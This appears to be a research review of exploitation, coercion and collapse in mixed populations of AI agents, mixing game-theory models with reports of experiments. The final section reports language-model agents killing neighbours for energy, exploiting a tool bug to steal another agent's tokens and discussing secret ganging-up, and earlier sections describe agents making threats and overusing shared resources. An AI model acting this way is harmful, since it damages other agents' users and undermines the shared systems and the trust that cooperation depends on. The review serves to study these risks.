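# Coercion and Collapse in Mixed Populations of AI Agents

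## What do coercion and collapse mean among AI agents?

AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task with little supervision, observing, remembering and acting as it goes. People and companies now run many of them, and the agents often draw on the same limited resources, such as bandwidth, paid credits, customers or a stock that regrows slowly. Their models come from different developers, who trained them separately and did not agree on how one firm's agents should treat another's. Will these agents share, or will they steal from and threaten each other, and can the group keep going? These questions became widely known when Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put agents from four developers into a simulated town for fifteen days in *Emergence World*.

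"Coercion" and "collapse" each cover several different events, and either can happen without the other. A group can ruin a shared supply without anyone making a threat, and agents can attack each other for days while all of them survive. Both terms therefore need clear definitions before we look at the evidence.

### Agents and populations

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a large language model plus the software "scaffolding" that lets it act. The scaffolding passes the model an observation, such as a web page or an account balance. The model writes a next step, the scaffolding turns that text into an action, and the result goes back to the model as the next observation. A memory system carries notes between turns of this loop. A script that calls a language model at fixed points is not an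 agent in this sense, because a programmer has already chosen the steps.

An agent's behaviour therefore depends on more than its model. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for a game in which each player either pays into a common pot or keeps the money. They then tested each strategy against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short four-player version. Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies paid in 68% of the time when the prompt asked for an "altruistic" or "prosocial" strategy, or used a similar word, and 8% of the time when it asked for a "selfish" or "opportunistic" one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rate fell only from 39% to 14%. The model and the prompt each made a large difference, though the strategies were pieces of code that the model wrote once, not agents running in a loop.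 An agent's disposition is its tendency to cooperate or exploit, whether that tendency comes from the model or the prompt.

An agent's behavior also depends on its memory and tools. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can lose track of earlier instructions as an interaction grows longer, that a small rewording of a request can change what they do, and that random sampling can make two runs with identical setups turn out differently. Tools limit what an agent can do, so an agent with no means of moving money cannot steal any, whatever its disposition. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that overuse a shared resource, sensibly argues for tests that specify the environment, instead of "treating cooperation as a stable property of a model".

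In a single-model population, every agent runs on the same model, though prompts and roles may differ. In a mixed population, the agents run on models from different developers. Agents that share a model tend to share its weaknesses, so one bad input can make them all fail at once. When agents run on different models, they may behave differently, and the behavior of one model's agents can determine what happens to the rest.

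*OpenSocialJax* (2026) describes an orchard shared by five agents, each running on a different model. An all-Claude Opus 5.5 team had kept its orchard alive far longer than the mixed team did. With only one Opus agent, the mixed team lost its trees as quickly as the other models' own teams had. In a second task, however, which needed some agents to spend time cleaning for everyone's benefit, the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus one. The Opus agent's return was much lower than it had been among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most.

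In an open mixed population, nobody controls how every agent is set up. Reid and colleagues consider only agents inside one organisation, which does have that control, and even there they caution that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

### One service, many assistants

In an example from Willis and colleagues, many AI assistants, each working for a different user, rely on the same online service through its API, the interface by which one program requests data or work from another. The service is rate-limited, meaning it can handle only so many requests, and it slows down for everyone when too many arrive. Each assistant can send requests as fast as possible for its own user or hold back so that the service stays quick. The assistants are anonymous and cannot negotiate. They also make decisions too fast for users to approve each one, so a user can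 do little more than set a general policy.

In the worked example that Willis and colleagues gave their models, six players each choose whether to give up 1 unit for the group. Every unit given up doubles in value, and all six players split the total equally. If "giving up a unit" means holding back on requests, and *c* agents hold back, each of them receives 2*c*/6, and each agent that takes heavily receives 2*c*/6 + 1.

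| Agents holding back | Agents taking heavily | Payoff to each that holds back | Payoff to each that takes heavily | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.00 | – | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 7 |
| 0 | 6 | – | 1.00 | 6 |

When all six agents hold back, as in the top row, each gets 2. If one switches to heavy use, it gets 2.67 and each of the other five drops to 1.67. An agent gains two thirds of a unit by switching, whatever the others do, but if all six switch, each gets 1, half of what restraint would have given them. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by taking more but all lose if all do so. The table understates the problem because every round starts afresh. With a stock that has to regrow, heavy use today also leaves less for everyone tomorrow.

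Willis and colleagues cite SourceHut, a company that hosts software code, as a real case of a small service under this kind of load. Crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages in bulk, were collecting its pages as training data for language models. On 17 March 2025 SourceHut (2025) opened a public notice about the disruption, in which its staff admitted to "running out of ideas". The same day, writing from inside the company, DeVault (2025) reported in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* that there were dozens of brief outages a week and that fending off the crawlers took anywhere from a fifth to all of DeVault's working time. The crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what automated visitors should leave alone. Their requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, each making no more than one request in any period SourceHut measured,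 so a rate limit that counts requests per address could not stop them.

Willis and colleagues write that crawlers "took down certain sites", and SourceHut's notice is labelled "168h 30m of downtime". That figure is the time between the notice's opening and closing. According to the notice's text, the countermeasures affected only the website, while API access and the operations programmers use to send and fetch code should have worked as normal. The incident is better described as a week of disruption with many short outages than as a week offline. SourceHut blocked several cloud providers outright, then installed a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before a page loads.

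The relief did not last. SourceHut's December notice, *git.sr.ht disrupted by LLM crawler botnets* (2025), reported severe slowdowns. In June, SourceHut (2026) described its code-hosting service as unstable and switched off many of its web pages to reduce the load. In August, SourceHut (2026) explained a change to its terms of service by saying that "vibe coded" projects, in which people leave most of the programming to AI, tended to waste shared build time and could themselves cause outages.

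The case is limited as evidence about agents. Nothing in SourceHut's account shows a language model deciding what to fetch, so the crawlers may have been ordinary software. Their operators' motives are also disputed. Willis and colleagues call the damage accidental, while DeVault calls the crawlers' evasions malicious. The harm fell mostly on SourceHut and its users, not on the crawlers' operators, which makes the case closer to dumping waste on a neighbour than to the situation in the table above. The case does show that automated clients can wear down a shared service without anyone issuing a threat.

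### Taking, deceiving, stealing and threatening

In the earlier example of assistants sharing a rate-limited service, one assistant sends every request the limit allows, which slows everyone else's replies. It has taken too much, perhaps without breaking any rule. A second falsely tells the others that its user has an emergency so that they hold back. A third gets hold of another user's access key and spends that user's credits. A fourth says it will flood the service unless the others stay off it until noon.

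All four assistants exploit others, in the general sense of gaining at their expense. In philosophy the word also carries a moral judgement. *Exploitation* (Wertheimer and Zwolinski, 2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone. Researchers who study agents can usually measure who gained and who lost, but fairness is much harder to judge, so the general sense is more practical for them.

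Only the fourth assistant has tried coercion. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets aside looser uses of the word that include social pressure or emotional manipulation. Applied to agents, coercion means using harm, or the threat of it, to make another agent give something up or comply. The thief with the access key is not coercing anyone, because the victim never has to do anything. An agent that damages a rival and demands nothing is committing violence, which may be worse than coercion but should be counted separately. The distinction matters for the simulated town, where Akkil and colleagues counted punches, thefts and arson together as crimes and did not systematically measure blackmail and coercion.

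Scarcity alone is not coercion, either. Kiener notes that almost all theorists require the pressure to come from a person or group rather than from circumstances. An assistant that cuts its requests because the service is slow is responding to a shortage, but if it cuts them because another assistant promised to slow the service, it is responding to a threat.

Some proposals are harder to classify. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off. Kiener takes the idea of a baseline from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which may be what normally happens or what morally ought to happen. Suppose an assistant has flooded the service every morning for a month and now proposes to stop if the others pay it. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how a decent user of the service would behave.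 Anyone looking for coercion in agents' messages has to choose a baseline, and how much they find can change with that choice.

Theorists also disagree about whether a failed threat is coercion. Kiener reports that most think it is not, because the victim must comply, and must do so to avoid the harm. Others count the attempt as coercion. For AI agents, it is more practical to record threats and compliance separately, because it is hard to establish why an agent complied. Reid and colleagues point out that when people say an agent is "planning", they mean that its output would suggest planning if a human had produced it. The terms "threatening" and "giving in" should be read with the same caution.

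An experiment can only reveal behavior that its setup allows. In the version of the shared service that Willis and colleagues describe, the assistants cannot talk, so they cannot lie to or threaten each other, and the only harm they can do is overuse the service. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which introduces a catalogue of multi-agent risks, uses "conflict" for any failure to cooperate that stems from differing goals. Silent overuse would count as conflict under that definition, even without hostility.

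### What collapses

Collapse is a lasting failure. A slow afternoon on the shared service doesn't count, because capacity comes back as soon as requests fall. At least three things can fail permanently. The stock can disappear, for instance if the provider closes the service. The agents can all shut down as they run out of credits. The common rules can also break down, if the assistants stop keeping to the quotas they agreed on.

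Each of these can happen without the others. Willis and colleagues include a game in which players harvest a stock that regrows. If every player harvests intensively in the first round, the stock falls to zero and stays there for the remaining nineteen rounds. The game doesn't include death, and intensive harvesting is a legal move, so the stock collapses without any player dying or breaking a rule.

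Agents can also fail while leaving plenty of resources unused. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports on 540 agents, of which 141 could stay solvent only by extracting a great deal, and could do so without harming anyone else. None of them adopted the maximum schedule, and 22–32% of the 141 became insolvent. Those were failures of individual agents, but in the simulated town a whole group failed. All ten agents running on GPT-5-mini died in a town with little violence, while all ten running on Gemini 3 Flash survived in one where prohibited acts accumulated to the end. Either town could be said to have collapsed, so the word alone doesn't distinguish the death of the agents from persistent rule-breaking.

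### Two claims to test

The first claim is that scarcity produces exploitation. The table gives a reason to expect this, since heavy use benefits the agent, but the agents that went insolvent in *Same Method, Different Task* show that need does not always lead to taking. A fair test would give the same agents a plentiful supply and then a short one, and check which acts become more common, since more overuse would not show that threats had increased.

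The second claim is that contact with exploitative agents changes how cooperative ones behave. Any change in a model's behaviour that comes from the other models present is a composition effect. Akkil and colleagues propose one kind, normative drift, in which agents adopt the norms that those around them act out. But a cooperative agent might instead be retaliating, or grabbing its share before the stock runs out, and the record would look much the same. A cooperative agent can also do worse among exploitative agents without changing its behaviour. The lone agent holding back in the table's fourth row gets 0.33 where it once got 2, though it behaves exactly as before. A test of the second claim therefore has to measure what the agent does rather than how well it fares, using the same prompt and tools in both populations.

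## Why would scarcity make exploitation pay?

Economists have found it hard to derive the claim that scarcity produces exploitation. In *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, Grossman and Mendoza (2002) called the claim "commonsensical" but wrote that it "is not easy to formalize", because when there is less of everything, there is also less to take. Whether a shortage makes taking more attractive depends on what agents can take, what they give up to take it and what happens to those who go without.

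### A stock that regrows

The harvest game of Willis and colleagues is a good place to start, because its rules are exact. A number of agents, *n*, share a stock *S*, which begins at its maximum, *k*. In each round a restrained agent takes *S*/(2*n*) and an over-user takes twice as much, *S*/*n*. If *c* agents are restrained, the harvest leaves

*S′* = *S* × *c*/(2*n*).

What remains then grows, and the next round's stock is

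*S′* + 2*S′*(1 − *S′*/*k*),

though it can never exceed *k*. When very little is left, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the remainder roughly triples. Nearer to capacity, growth slows.

These two steps determine whether the stock lasts. The harvest multiplies the stock by *c*/(2*n*), and growth multiplies what is left by at most three, so the stock changes each round by a factor of at most 3*c*/(2*n*). A depleted stock can recover only if this factor is above 1, which requires *c*/*n*, the share of agents that show restraint, to be above two thirds. If the share is two thirds or less, the stock shrinks every round towards zero, however large it was at the start. If the share is higher, the stock settles at *k*(3*x* − 2)/*x*², where *x* = *c*/*n*.

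The results below are for four agents and a capacity of 16. The twenty-round totals assume that no agent changes course.

| Over-users among the four | Long-run stock | Restrained agent, per round in the long run | Over-user, per round in the long run | Restrained agent, total over 20 rounds | Over-user, total over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2.00 | – | 40 | – |
| 1 | 7.1 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 23 | 46 |
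| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

A lone over-user eventually earns 1.78 a round, less than the 2 it would have earned by holding back like everyone else. But it earns twice as much as its neighbours, so anyone who judges agents by comparing them would think it was doing well.

The loss also takes a long time to arrive. The over-user takes 4 in the first round and more than 2 in each of the first twelve. Willis and colleagues' games last twenty rounds, over which it collects about 46, compared with 40 under full restraint. It would fall behind only around round 50. In a game of ordinary length, over-use therefore leaves the over-user better off and its three neighbours worse off.

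A second over-user pushes the group below the threshold. Each of the two then collects about 12 over twenty rounds, whereas an agent that stays restrained beside a single over-user collects 23. Every agent therefore does best as the only over-user, but once one has taken that position, the others do best to stay restrained. The exploiter never has to threaten them. Game theorists call this structure Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

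The problem is worse in larger groups because each agent bears less of the damage it does. With five agents and a capacity of 20, a lone over-user earns 2.5 a round forever instead of 2, so it never has a selfish reason to stop. With 64 agents, switching to over-use still raises an agent's earnings, even in the long run, until 20 have switched. By then, the over-users themselves get about 0.53 a round instead of 2. The stock is down to 13% of capacity, and two more over-users would deplete it completely.

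None of this shows that shortage causes over-use. Over-using doubles an agent's take at any stock level, so the extra amount is small when the stock is low. But each extra unit taken does more damage as the stock falls. If all four agents are restrained and the stock is full, taking one extra unit leaves one unit less for the next round, while taking it from a nearly empty stock leaves three units less. So in this game scarcity makes over-use more harmful without making it more tempting, and a far-sighted agent should hold back more as the stock falls.

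### Producing or seizing

An agent in the harvest game cannot take anything from a particular neighbour. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas developed a model in which agents can take from each other, and *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) sets it out in full. Two agents each have *R* units of some resource, such as working time, which they split between producing and seizing. Whatever they produce goes into one pile, and each agent's share of the pile equals its share of the total seizing effort.

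Seizing need not be violent. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) applies the same kind of formula to lawsuits and lobbying, where the effort goes into persuading a judge or a politician. For AI agents, that effort might be the computation they use to argue over who gets the credits.

If the two agents put *G*₁ and *G*₂ into seizing, the pile is 2*R* − *G*₁ − *G*₂, and the first agent receives

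*G*₁/(*G*₁ + *G*₂) × (2*R* − *G*₁ − *G*₂) = 2*R* × *G*₁/(*G*₁ + *G*₂) − *G*₁.

On the right-hand side, the agent's payoff is its share of 2*R* minus its own effort. One more unit of effort lowers the payoff by 1 and raises the agent's share by 2*R* × *G*₂/(*G*₁ + *G*₂)². The payoff is highest where these two amounts are equal. Identical agents choose the same effort *G*, so the condition becomes *R*/(2*G*) = 1, which gives *G* = *R*/2.

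Each agent spends half of what it has on seizing and ends up with *R*/2, half of what it would have had if both had only produced. Neither can do better by changing its spending alone. If *R* is 10 and the other agent spends 5 on seizing, an agent that spends nothing ends up with nothing, one that spends 4 ends up with 4.89 and one that spends 5 ends up with 5. In *To Prey or Not to Prey?*, Wittenberg describes the model as a continuous form of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

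Agents spend half their resources on seizing, whatever *R* is. Agents with 10 units spend 5, and agents with 2 units spend 1. The prize and what agents give up to pursue it shrink in proportion, so scarcity alone does not change the balance between producing and seizing.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas also give a more general version, in which the share of resources devoted to seizing is *m*/(*m* + 1), where *m* measures how strongly a lead in effort increases an agent's winnings. A more decisive contest wastes more, but the share still does not depend on *R*. It does depend on *R* if the contest turns on the difference in effort instead of the ratio. Under the usual formula for
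 that кейс, each agent keeps a fixed amount in production and puts everything above it into seizing. Agents with less than that amount do not fight, so scarcity reduces conflict. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, likewise found that two parties need not fight even when they meet only once. The theory gives no general reason to presume that shortage breeds fighting, and in 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate these formulas from data.

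Being poorer than one's neighbour is different from facing a general shortage. If one agent has 12 units and the other has 8, both still spend 5 on seizing in the basic model. That is 42% of the richer agent's resources and 63% of the poorer one's, and each ends up with 5. This is an extreme case of the pattern Hirshleifer (1991) described in *The Paradox of Power*, in which poorer contenders have reason to fight harder and often gain on richer ones.

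Skill has a similar effect. If one of two equally endowed agents produces twice as much per unit of work, it gives up more output when it spends time seizing, so it seizes less and gets only 41% of the pile. In a mixed population, the model that is best at the task could end up supporting the others.

### When survival is at stake

The result changes if an agent needs some minimum to keep running. Suppose each agent shuts down unless it ends up with at least 12 units, and values only its own survival. If each starts with 15, both can produce in peace, end up with 15 and survive, so neither gains anything by seizing the other's units.

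If the starting amount is cut to 10, an equal division leaves each agent with 10, and both shut down. The whole pile of 20 would keep one of them running, so if neither is seizing, the first to put in any effort can save itself, and peace is no longer stable. If effort sets each agent's odds of winning the entire pile, and the two are evenly matched, both will keep adding effort until the pile is only just large enough for one survivor. That happens at 4 units each, so seizing now takes 40% of their resources, up from nothing. Below a starting amount of 6, even the whole pile cannot save either agent, so there is no point in seizing it. The dangerous range is where the minimum lies between *R* and 2*R*, because there is enough for one agent but not for both.

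Real thresholds are rarely this sharp. Grossman and Mendoza let the chance of survival rise gradually with consumption, in a large population that divides its time between leisure and competing for resources. The share of time that goes into competing is

(*α* + *q′*(*E*) × *E* × *V*)/*γ*,

up to a maximum of 1. Here *E* is the resources available per person, *V* is the value of surviving, and *q′*(*E*) is how much one more unit improves the odds of survival. The constants *α* and *γ* are the weights people put on consumption and leisure. If consumption had no effect on survival, the share would be *α*/*γ* whatever the level of resources. With survival included, a fall in *E* has two opposite effects. Each unit matters more for staying alive, but each hour of grabbing brings in fewer units. Grossman and Mendoza assume that the survival effect is the stronger one when resources are scarce,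 and their conclusion depends on it.

The same formula also implies that people compete harder in a temporary shortage than in a permanent one, because expecting plenty later makes it more valuable to survive now. By this logic, agents that are short of credits the day before a refill would be more dangerous than agents that are always short.

A survival threshold also weakens deterrence. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) simulates individuals who can work alone, cooperate for a 20% return or try to exploit a cooperating group. Exploitation succeeds two times in three, and the punishment for failure is just large enough to bring the average gain to zero. Exploiting is a poor choice for someone comfortably above the threshold, but for someone below it, a successful theft is the quickest way back up and punishment cannot make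 things much worse. For the most desperate individuals, exploiting remains the best choice even when it is almost certain to fail and the penalty is heavy.

De Courson and Nettle then simulated whole populations of 500 and found that the outcome depended on how unequally resources were distributed. With an average of 5.5 units and a standard deviation of 3, nearly everyone ended up cooperating, but when the standard deviation was 4 and the average stayed the same, cooperation vanished within a few rounds. Exploitation by only about a tenth of the population at the start was enough to destroy trust, after which the better-off worked alone and the desperate kept trying to steal. Average wealth is therefore a poor guide to whether a group is at risk, and the number of members close to desperation matters more.

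Evidence from people gives this some support. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* reports an experiment in which falling below a threshold led participants to steal, and stealing reduced trust and cooperation, although only a small cash bonus was at stake. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, reached the related conclusion that groups with no authority above them stay stable only if incomes exceed a viability minimum and extra fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns.

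### When a threat is believable

Coercion works through force or threats, so seizing alone does not count. Suppose an assistant on the shared service demands 3 credits from another and threatens to flood the service if it doesn't get them. Flooding would cost the victim 5 credits and the threatener 1. A victim that believes the threat should pay. But if the victim refuses, flooding would lose the threatener 1 credit and gain it nothing, so a self-interested agent would drop the matter. A victim that works this out will refuse. A threat is credible only if carrying it out would be the threatener's best choice after the victim refuses.

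Threateners can change that choice in advance. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how parties gain by limiting their own options, and Reinhard Selten later formalised the idea. The assistant could start a script that floods the service at noon unless payment arrives, and give up the ability to cancel it. Repetition can also change the choice, since losing 1 today may be worth it if a reputation for following through brings in 3 from each later victim. The model in *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* includes a defensive version of this reputation effect, in which violence signals toughness and so lowers an individual's risk of being exploited.

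Language models make conditional threats, with mixed results. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises and counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and repeatedly failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and kept its actions closer to what it said. Opponents noted this difference in their reasoning, but the two models' threats were followed by de-escalation at nearly the same rate, 27% and 29%. We cannot tell from these figures whether the threats caused any of the de-escalation without also knowing how often opponents backed down when nobody had threatened them.

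### Punishment and feuds

The same power to harm can also protect cooperation. In the six-agent example from the previous section, a lone heavy user gets 2.67 instead of 2, and universal heavy use leaves each agent with 1. Suppose all agents hold back until one cheats, after which they all take heavily forever. The cheat gains 0.67 once and loses 1 in every later round. If each round has a probability *δ* of being followed by another, the expected number of later rounds is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so cheating brings no net gain once *δ* reaches 0.4. The threat is credible because, when everyone else takes heavily, an agent gets 1 by joining in and only 0.33 by holding back.

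According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Robert Aumann showed that peaceful cooperation is often an equilibrium of a repeated game, even between parties with strong short-run conflicts of interest. Cooperation can still fail if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can be punished later for what they do in that round, so in this example all six take heavily. Restraint in the round before therefore can't preserve cooperation in the last one, so all six take heavily then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

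Punishment also has to target the right agent. The players in Willis and colleagues' games see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they cannot single out a cheat. In the harvest game, agents that retaliate by over-using the stock can ruin what they meant to defend. A targeted penalty avoids this. *Cleanup* is a simulated game in which apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In the version that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes, an agent can give up 1 point to take 50 from a rival of its choice. It could use this penalty to discipline a rival that never cleans, but it could also bully one that does, at the same small loss to itself.

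Retaliation can prolong conflict even when both sides would prefer peace. Suppose two agents each copy the other's last move. Each earns 3 when both hold back and 1 when both take heavily. If only one takes heavily, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. When one takes heavily by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they keep alternating between 4 and 0, so each averages 2 instead of 3. An agent that sometimes doesn't retaliate can end this cycle, but it will also leave some deliberate cheating unpunished.

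When a fight removes the loser for good, agents that value the future more can be more willing to fight, even though they have more to lose. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show this in a two-period model. The agents can divide today's resource peacefully, in which case both must arm again tomorrow, or they can fight, and the winner has tomorrow's resource to itself. If they value tomorrow as much as today and *m* is 1, both prefer to fight as long as fighting destroys less than a fifth of the resource. If they give tomorrow only half the weight, the limit falls to a seventh. In a population of AI agents, the incentive to fight may therefore depend heavily on whether one agent can permanently shut down another.

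Agents can also spend less on arms by settling their disputes in a way that gives threats less weight. Suppose two agents have 10 units each, *m* is still 1, and an open fight would destroy half of their output. If they divide the output according to their odds of winning a fight, each still spends 5 on arms and ends up with 5. If they instead give each agent what it could expect from a fight and then split the output saved by not fighting equally, Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formulas imply that each spends 3.3 and ends up with 6.7, without any outside enforcer.

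### Learned aggression in *Gathering*

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early test with artificial agents, and it predates today's language-model agents. It put two agents in a small grid world called *Gathering*, where each apple was worth 1 point and grew back a set time after being collected. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed its rival from the game for a while. Firing earned no points, so it was useful only for collecting apples without competition.

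The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error, without instructions. After 40 million steps of training, they fired often in worlds where apples grew back slowly and much less where apples were plentiful. They also fired more when a hit removed the rival for longer. When Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive agents with peaceful ones and recorded the scores, most of the social dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns knocking each other out, so each got some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got none.

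In *Gathering*, scarcity does come first, because Leibo and colleagues set the regrowth time themselves and aggression followed. Scarcity matters there because when apples are plentiful, one agent cannot pick them all, so it gains nothing by removing its rival. It made no difference in the contest model, where an agent can always use a larger share. Scarcity raises the return to aggression when it makes a previously harmless rival an obstacle.

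Patience had the same effect as in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model. Except when apples were very abundant, agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, because the benefit of a hit comes only later. Larger networks were also more aggressive, apparently because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, *Wolfpack*, where two wolves get more reward by hunting together, cooperation was the harder skill and larger networks cooperated more. Greater ability therefore helps agents learn whichever rewarding behaviour is harder, which may be aggression or cooperation.

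*Gathering* cannot show a commons collapsing, because the apples reappear on a timer no matter how many the agents pick. It also tests what agents learn from rewards over millions of steps. Language-model agents are already trained when they start and can read the rules, so they might attack in the first round or never.

### Where language models may not fit

The formulas above assume that agents pursue a fixed payoff, but language models also respond to how a prompt is worded. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after prompts that primed them with coercion, and an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. Telling an agent that it is "fighting to survive" could similarly increase escalation, even if the supply stayed the same.

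The survival argument applies only to agents that place a high value on their own survival. A person near starvation does, and *Gathering* agents behave as if they value whatever earns them points. A language-model agent may treat running out of credits as a disaster, as one more fact about the task, or as a problem for its user to solve. The agents in the previous section that went insolvent when they could have earned income harmlessly suggest that we cannot assume a survival motive.

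Threats and punishments depend on memory. An agent that has lost track of what it threatened ten turns ago cannot be relied on to carry out the threat, and it may not remember which neighbour cheated. Its developer could fix this with a few lines of code that make the agent retaliate automatically, which would make its threats more credible and its feuds harder to stop.

The models also treat each agent's choice as independent of the others'. That is doubtful in a single-model population, where agents with similar prompts are likely to over-use the stock together, so none can count on being the lone over-user that collects 46 while its neighbours get 23. An agent can reach that position more easily in a mixed population, where one developer's agents may hold back while another's do not.

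## Do AI agents turn on each other when resources run short?

In the most direct test so far, agents running on three of the eight models tested killed a neighbour for its energy. Most other experiments give agents no way to attack. In those, agents facing a shortage mainly overuse a shared supply, and it is often unclear whether they were greedy or planned badly.

### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested this in a version of Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation whose agents follow simple rules to compete for resources on a grid. In the new version, a language model controlled each agent. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put or sending a message used 1, and reproducing used 150. Reaching a food source gave an agent 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also give energy to a neighbour, or kill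 a neighbour and take its energy.

The prompt included no goal, not even survival, but it did include the option to "attack and kill other agents" for energy, and the form the agents filled in each turn had a line for naming a target. Masumori and Ikegami also tried the wordings "attack and eliminate" and plain "attack", with similar results. The study therefore shows how agents use an attack that the prompt describes, but not whether they would have thought of one themselves.

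In the harshest trials, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food on the grid. An agent that stood still could last about 20 turns, and killing the other at once would roughly double that. Agents could see only a small patch of the grid, so they may have seen the extra turns as a chance to find food. Masumori and Ikegami report percentages without the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations also fit six trials per model. The table therefore converts the percentages to counts out of six.

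| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked when told it was a game | Larger simulation with food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Occasional attacks, much sharing |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | Not described |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Some attacks, some sharing |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Not described |
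| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Not described |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Not described |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | No attacks, little sharing |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Not described |

In their abstract, Masumori and Ikegami report attack rates above 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that rate. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they also count among the larger models, never attacked. GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one when they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", but with so few trials, a gap that large would turn up about 8% of the time even if the sentence made no difference.

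We also can't tell from the study how much of the attacking was due to scarcity. In the larger simulation in the last column, which ran for 1,000 steps with up to 60 agents, agents on two of the three models described there attacked even though the grid had food. But that simulation also differed from the two-agent trials in group size, length and spacing, and Masumori and Ikegami don't report attack rates that would allow a comparison.

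Another of their experiments casts doubt on their interpretation of the attacks as a sign of a survival instinct. They told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone and warned them that stepping on the poison would kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed its neighbour in half the trials, obeyed every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had never attacked and usually gave energy away, obeyed in only two of six trials. If a single drive to survive caused both the attacks and the avoidance of poison, we would expect the models that killed to be the ones that avoided the poison.

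Agents can also discover a way to take from each other that nobody has mentioned. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats gave five GPT-5.6 agents 2,000 output tokens each, put another 2,000 in a common pool and told them to live as long as possible. The tool for drawing on the pool let an agent name the source, and because of a coding mistake that snats decided to keep, it also accepted another agent's name. The agents found this out, and one took 1,750 tokens from another. They also discussed secretly ganging up on other agents, though they did so in a forum that every agent could read.

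In another run that snats describes, agents had larger budgets and long random names, and there was a rush on the pool followed by cooperation. This evidence is anecdotal because there were only a handful of runs and several things changed between them. It does show that agents may steal even when the prompt doesn't list stealing as an option.

### Emptying a shared stock

Research on language models that share a renewable resource began with GovSim, a simulation for studying over-use. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's choices and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent, but if fewer than 5 tons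 remain, the fish die out. Versions with a pasture and a polluted river use the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with all five agents using the same model, and ran each version five times. GPT-4o did best, keeping the stock alive for the full twelve months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Most of the other models never kept it alive that long, and many emptied it in the first month. Emptying it in the first month gave each agent 20 tons, while taking 10 tons a month would have given each agent 120 over the year.

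These GovSim groups failed even though the lake had plenty of fish and agents didn't need any to stay in the game. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested agents that did need the resource. Each of the five agents had to obtain 7 units a round, from its catch or its savings, or leave the game for good. Rehm ran eight newer models five times each at three levels of supply.

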